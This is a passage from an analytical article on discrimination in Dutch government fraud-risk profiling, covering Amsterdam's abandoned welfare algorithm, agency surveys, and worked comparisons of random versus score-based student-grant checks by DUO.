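Here FPR is the rate in the third row, p is the share of the group worth investigating, w is the rate in the last row, and TPR is the share of applications worth investigating that the model flags. This gives an FPR of 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants. If p differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot have the same FPR, w and TPR for both. A poor model may have room to improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. In Amsterdam, however, the gap in the last row did grow after the city had narrowed the others.

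#### Reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

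To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases were worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as 1.25, the non-Western group has a weighted total of 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not. Swapping the weights does the same for the Western group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains nothing from features that only stand in for nationality.

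In the city's tests, the correction made the share of wrongly flagged people almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also showed a 20 per cent gain in accuracy over caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that migrant women, for example, could still be treated unfairly even if the average for migrants looked right.

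#### The pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections led the city to drop features, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked for the experiment to end. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

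The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications between spring and summer 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women, and a gap that large would arise about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The pilot was also too small to show that the model was fair. Paul de Koning,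 who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and the team wanted about another year of testing.

In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, marks the model as out of use but still lists the advantages the city had expected, including more equal treatment.

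The outcome gives both sides some support. A defender of repair can say the safeguards worked, because the city measured the bias, published its model and stopped after one pilot. De Zwart draws the opposite lesson, since the city used nearly every tool experts recommend and still could not produce a fair model. The city's experience applies only partly to DUO. Correcting a trained model on old data does not guarantee fairness for new applicants, but DUO's fixed rule with three features has no training data to correct, and its disparity can be recalculated whenever the population changes.

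Amsterdam then returned to selection by caseworkers, even though its own analysis had documented their bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

### Prohibiting profiling unless it is safe

Amnesty International wants the law to prohibit risk profiling unless an agency can guarantee equal treatment and protect people's other rights. The main argument for this is that the scandals in childcare benefits, in Rotterdam and at DUO came to light only after profiling had been used for years. Under a prohibition with exceptions, an agency would have to produce its evidence before scoring anyone, instead of leaving wrongly selected people to uncover the problem.

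In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that agencies may use automated profiles to select people for checks, without a specific law, if they meet five conditions, and the cabinet accepted this advice. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) examined whether agencies meet these conditions. The research firm Pro Facto carried out the study with a consultancy for a network of about eighty public service bodies.

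Of the 50 bodies that answered the question, 22 per cent said they used automated risk selection, 68 per cent said they did not, and 10 per cent did not know. The researchers also interviewed staff of eleven bodies:

| Condition | What the interviews showed |
|---|---|
| Study and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, using validated statistics | The researchers could not establish that any tool rested on such statistics. Agencies had generally not considered discrimination explicitly. |
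| Check for discrimination periodically | All agencies evaluated their tools, but some looked mainly at whether the software worked. |
| Let a person make a meaningful judgement before there are legal consequences | Nearly all had a person decide. Some of these staff did not know how the tool had selected a case. |
| Avoid other significant effects, such as repeated checks on the same person | The researchers saw no sign of this but could not rule it out for older tools. |
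| Tell people about the selection | Many agencies were still working out how. |

Most of the interviewed agencies did not yet test explicitly for indirect discrimination. Most tools were simple decision trees, which suggests that Dutch government uses rules like DUO's more often than machine learning. One agency aimed for a hit rate of no more than 50 per cent, because it thought a higher one would mean focusing too narrowly on certain groups. DUO's process would have met that target in both 2014 and 2019, so meeting the target does not prevent a large disparity.

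These findings support Amnesty's view that conditional permission does little if agencies don't check that the conditions are met. They are only indicative, since only 58 per cent of the 86 bodies answered even the basic question about use, and the researchers relied on what staff told them without examining the tools. The findings also point to a practical problem for any prohibition, because some agencies are still listing the tools they have.

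The word "guarantee" in Amnesty's exception is a further difficulty. Hilde Weerts, who studied Dutch agencies' tests for bias, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to prevent algorithmic discrimination completely, and that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If so, the exception, read literally, would never apply. A workable version would have to state what an agency must show beforehand, such as selection rates by origin and evidence from a random sample to support each feature. Weerts finds it a difficult question whether agencies should stop using algorithms for fraud detection altogether.

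### Ending data-driven profiling

The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after the childcare-benefits scandal, thinks agencies should stop using risk scores. It gave this advice in a report on data-driven profiling in May 2026 and repeated it in its final report in June. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, it argues that filtering people by postcode, education, income or similar features can easily lead to unlawful distinctions. It recommends that agencies pick people at random or check everyone, which it considers fairer, easier to explain and less likely to require expensive repairs afterwards. It also criticised DUO for not looking properly into alternatives to the algorithm.

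As a fallback, the commission adds that an agency that continues profiling should first show that it is necessary and proportionate, and test whether it has a discriminatory effect. In practice this is close to Amnesty's position. The government seems to have given no formal response to the advice to stop. DUO's work on a new system and Letschert's promise of a review suggest that it prefers the fallback.

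Stopping an algorithm does not remove the disparity that caseworkers' choices can introduce, but random selection does. Amsterdam gave up its model but still relied on its caseworkers' choices. At DUO, caseworkers had added more to the disparity than the score had, so banning only the score would have left the larger part in place. An employee at one of the agencies in the Pro Facto study said that staff who see only rule-breakers come to think that people in general tend to break the rules. Random checks also correct this impression, although they are expensive.

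However, selecting students at random does not make the rest of the process fair. Students like Mohammed and Maureen could still lose their grants in the same way after a random visit.

Home visits cannot cover everyone. At DUO's original target of 4,000 a year, visiting the 248,650 recipients of 2014 would have taken 62 years. Checking everyone would have to be done through documents or registers.

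### What 1,000 checks would find

The table uses figures from earlier checks to give a rough comparison of the methods, with 1,000 completed checks under each. For the first and third methods, the number of students without misuse who had a non-European migration background is based on the assumption that misuse was equally common in all groups. For the old process, the number comes from DUO's records.

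| How DUO picks the students | Misuse found | No misuse found | Of these, with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 2014 | 36 | 964 | about 210 |
| At random, since mid-2023 | 5 | 995 | unknown |
| At random among those rated high or very high risk, 2014 | 143 | 857 | about 310 |
| At random among those within 5 km of their parents, 2014 | 141 | 859 | unknown |
| The same distance rule, MBO students in 2017 | 11 | 989 | unknown |
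| By score and caseworkers, 2014 | 442 | 558 | about 250 |

The third and fourth methods are almost equal, so a rule based on distance alone would have done about as well as the whole score in 2014. The sample is small, so the true number for the distance rule could be from 70 to 240. Among MBO students in 2017, the distance rule did worse than random checks, which found about 38 cases per 1,000.

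The last column contains the best argument for selection. To find 100 cases in 2014, DUO would have needed about 2,800 random visits, roughly 590 of them to students with a non-European migration background who had done nothing wrong. The old process needed about 230 visits, about 60 of them to such students. Someone who cares only about reducing the number of needless visits, even within the disadvantaged group, would prefer the old process.

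One reply is that discrimination law compares groups. Random visits reach students without misuse at the same rate in every group, while the old process reached them three times as often in one group. Another is that DUO does not have to find 100 cases. It could make 1,000 random visits and accept finding fewer. The comparison also relies on DUO's own findings of misuse, which required little proof. But even if a quarter of them were wrong, the old process would have found more than 300 cases per 1,000 checks, so such errors do not remove the difference.

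### How the answer depends on the harm of a visit

Whether the needless visits are worth it depends on what a visit costs the person who receives it. Suppose a finding of misuse is worth €2,500 to the state, about one year's difference in the grant for a vocational student. The gains from a method then cancel out if the harm of each needless visit equals:

harm = €2,500 × misuse found / no misuse found

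This limit is about €90 for random checks at the 2014 rate and €14 at the rate since 2023. It is about €420 for a random draw among those rated high or very high risk, and about €2,000 for the old process. If harm is the only consideration, a person who thinks a needless visit does €200 worth of harm should therefore reject random visits and accept both methods that use the score. At €1,000, only the old process is acceptable. If a finding of misuse is worth twice as much, all these limits double.

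The government offers €500 to students who were visited but not fined or told to repay, which in effect puts a price on such a visit. The amount also compensates for discriminatory selection and a violation of privacy, so a random visit probably does less harm. If the harm of each visit is set at €500, only the old process passes, even though the government offers the payment because that process was unlawful. The calculation is weak because it treats harm as the same for every visit. Being picked for resembling a suspect group is worse than being picked by lot, and it also harms others in the group who never receive a visit.

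The cost of the inspectors would lower every limit. At the 2014 rate, random visits bring in €90 each on average, which almost certainly does not cover two inspectors and a report. Random visits are therefore hard to defend as a way of recovering money. They are useful instead for measuring how much misuse there is and in which groups, which takes a few thousand visits over several years, and for showing that anyone may be checked.

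Random checks probably deter few students who think only about money. A first offender had to repay the excess grant plus a fine of up to half of it, so misuse was profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above two in three. In 2014, checking 3,180 students at random would have covered 1.3 per cent of recipients. The old process caught about one in seven of those misusing the grant, also far below two in three. Most students follow the rules for reasons that have little to do with the chance of a visit.

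The state commission's financial argument is strong in this case. Cancelling the old decisions and paying damages is expected to cost €141 million. That is about €5,900 for each home visit made under the old system, more than five times what a completed visit in 2014 brought in at €2,500 per case. The state may also now be losing only about €3 million a year to misuse, if the misuse rate is really 0.54 per cent and as many students receive the grant as in 2014.

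### Asking for documents before visiting

An agency can also make each check less harmful without changing whom it selects. Instead of accepting information only after a visit, DUO could first ask for documents, such as a rental contract or proof of rent payments, and visit only people whose answers leave doubts.

Invented figures can illustrate how much this might achieve. Suppose DUO writes to 1,000 randomly chosen students, of whom 36 are misusing the grant. If 900 of the 964 who are not misusing it send convincing documents, and 10 of the 36 send convincing false ones, DUO has 90 students left to visit and finds misuse among 26 of them. The hit rate is 29 per cent, twice that of the score without caseworkers, and DUO has not used any profile. It misses 10 cases that a visit might have found, but 900 students who are not misusing the grant avoid a visit.

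Letters are cheap, so DUO could write to many more students than it could visit. Weerts suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place, and asking every recipient each year to confirm their address would also prevent some of it.

Another option is to use scores where a mistake does little damage. De Zwart proposed that Amsterdam look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. One agency in the Pro Facto study already uses an algorithm to select clients for extra help, adds random clients to the list, and doesn't tell its advisers which clients were chosen at random. A person selected by mistake gets an offer they can decline. Bias would still matter, since a group that scores too low would miss out on help.

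Requests for documents can also affect groups unequally. A student who rents a room has a contract and bank transfers, while one who lives rent-free with an aunt or grandmother may have neither. Students with a migration background may well be in the second situation more often, so the visits still needed after the letters could again go mostly to them. DUO could accept a signed statement from the relative, but a false statement would be just as easy to sign.
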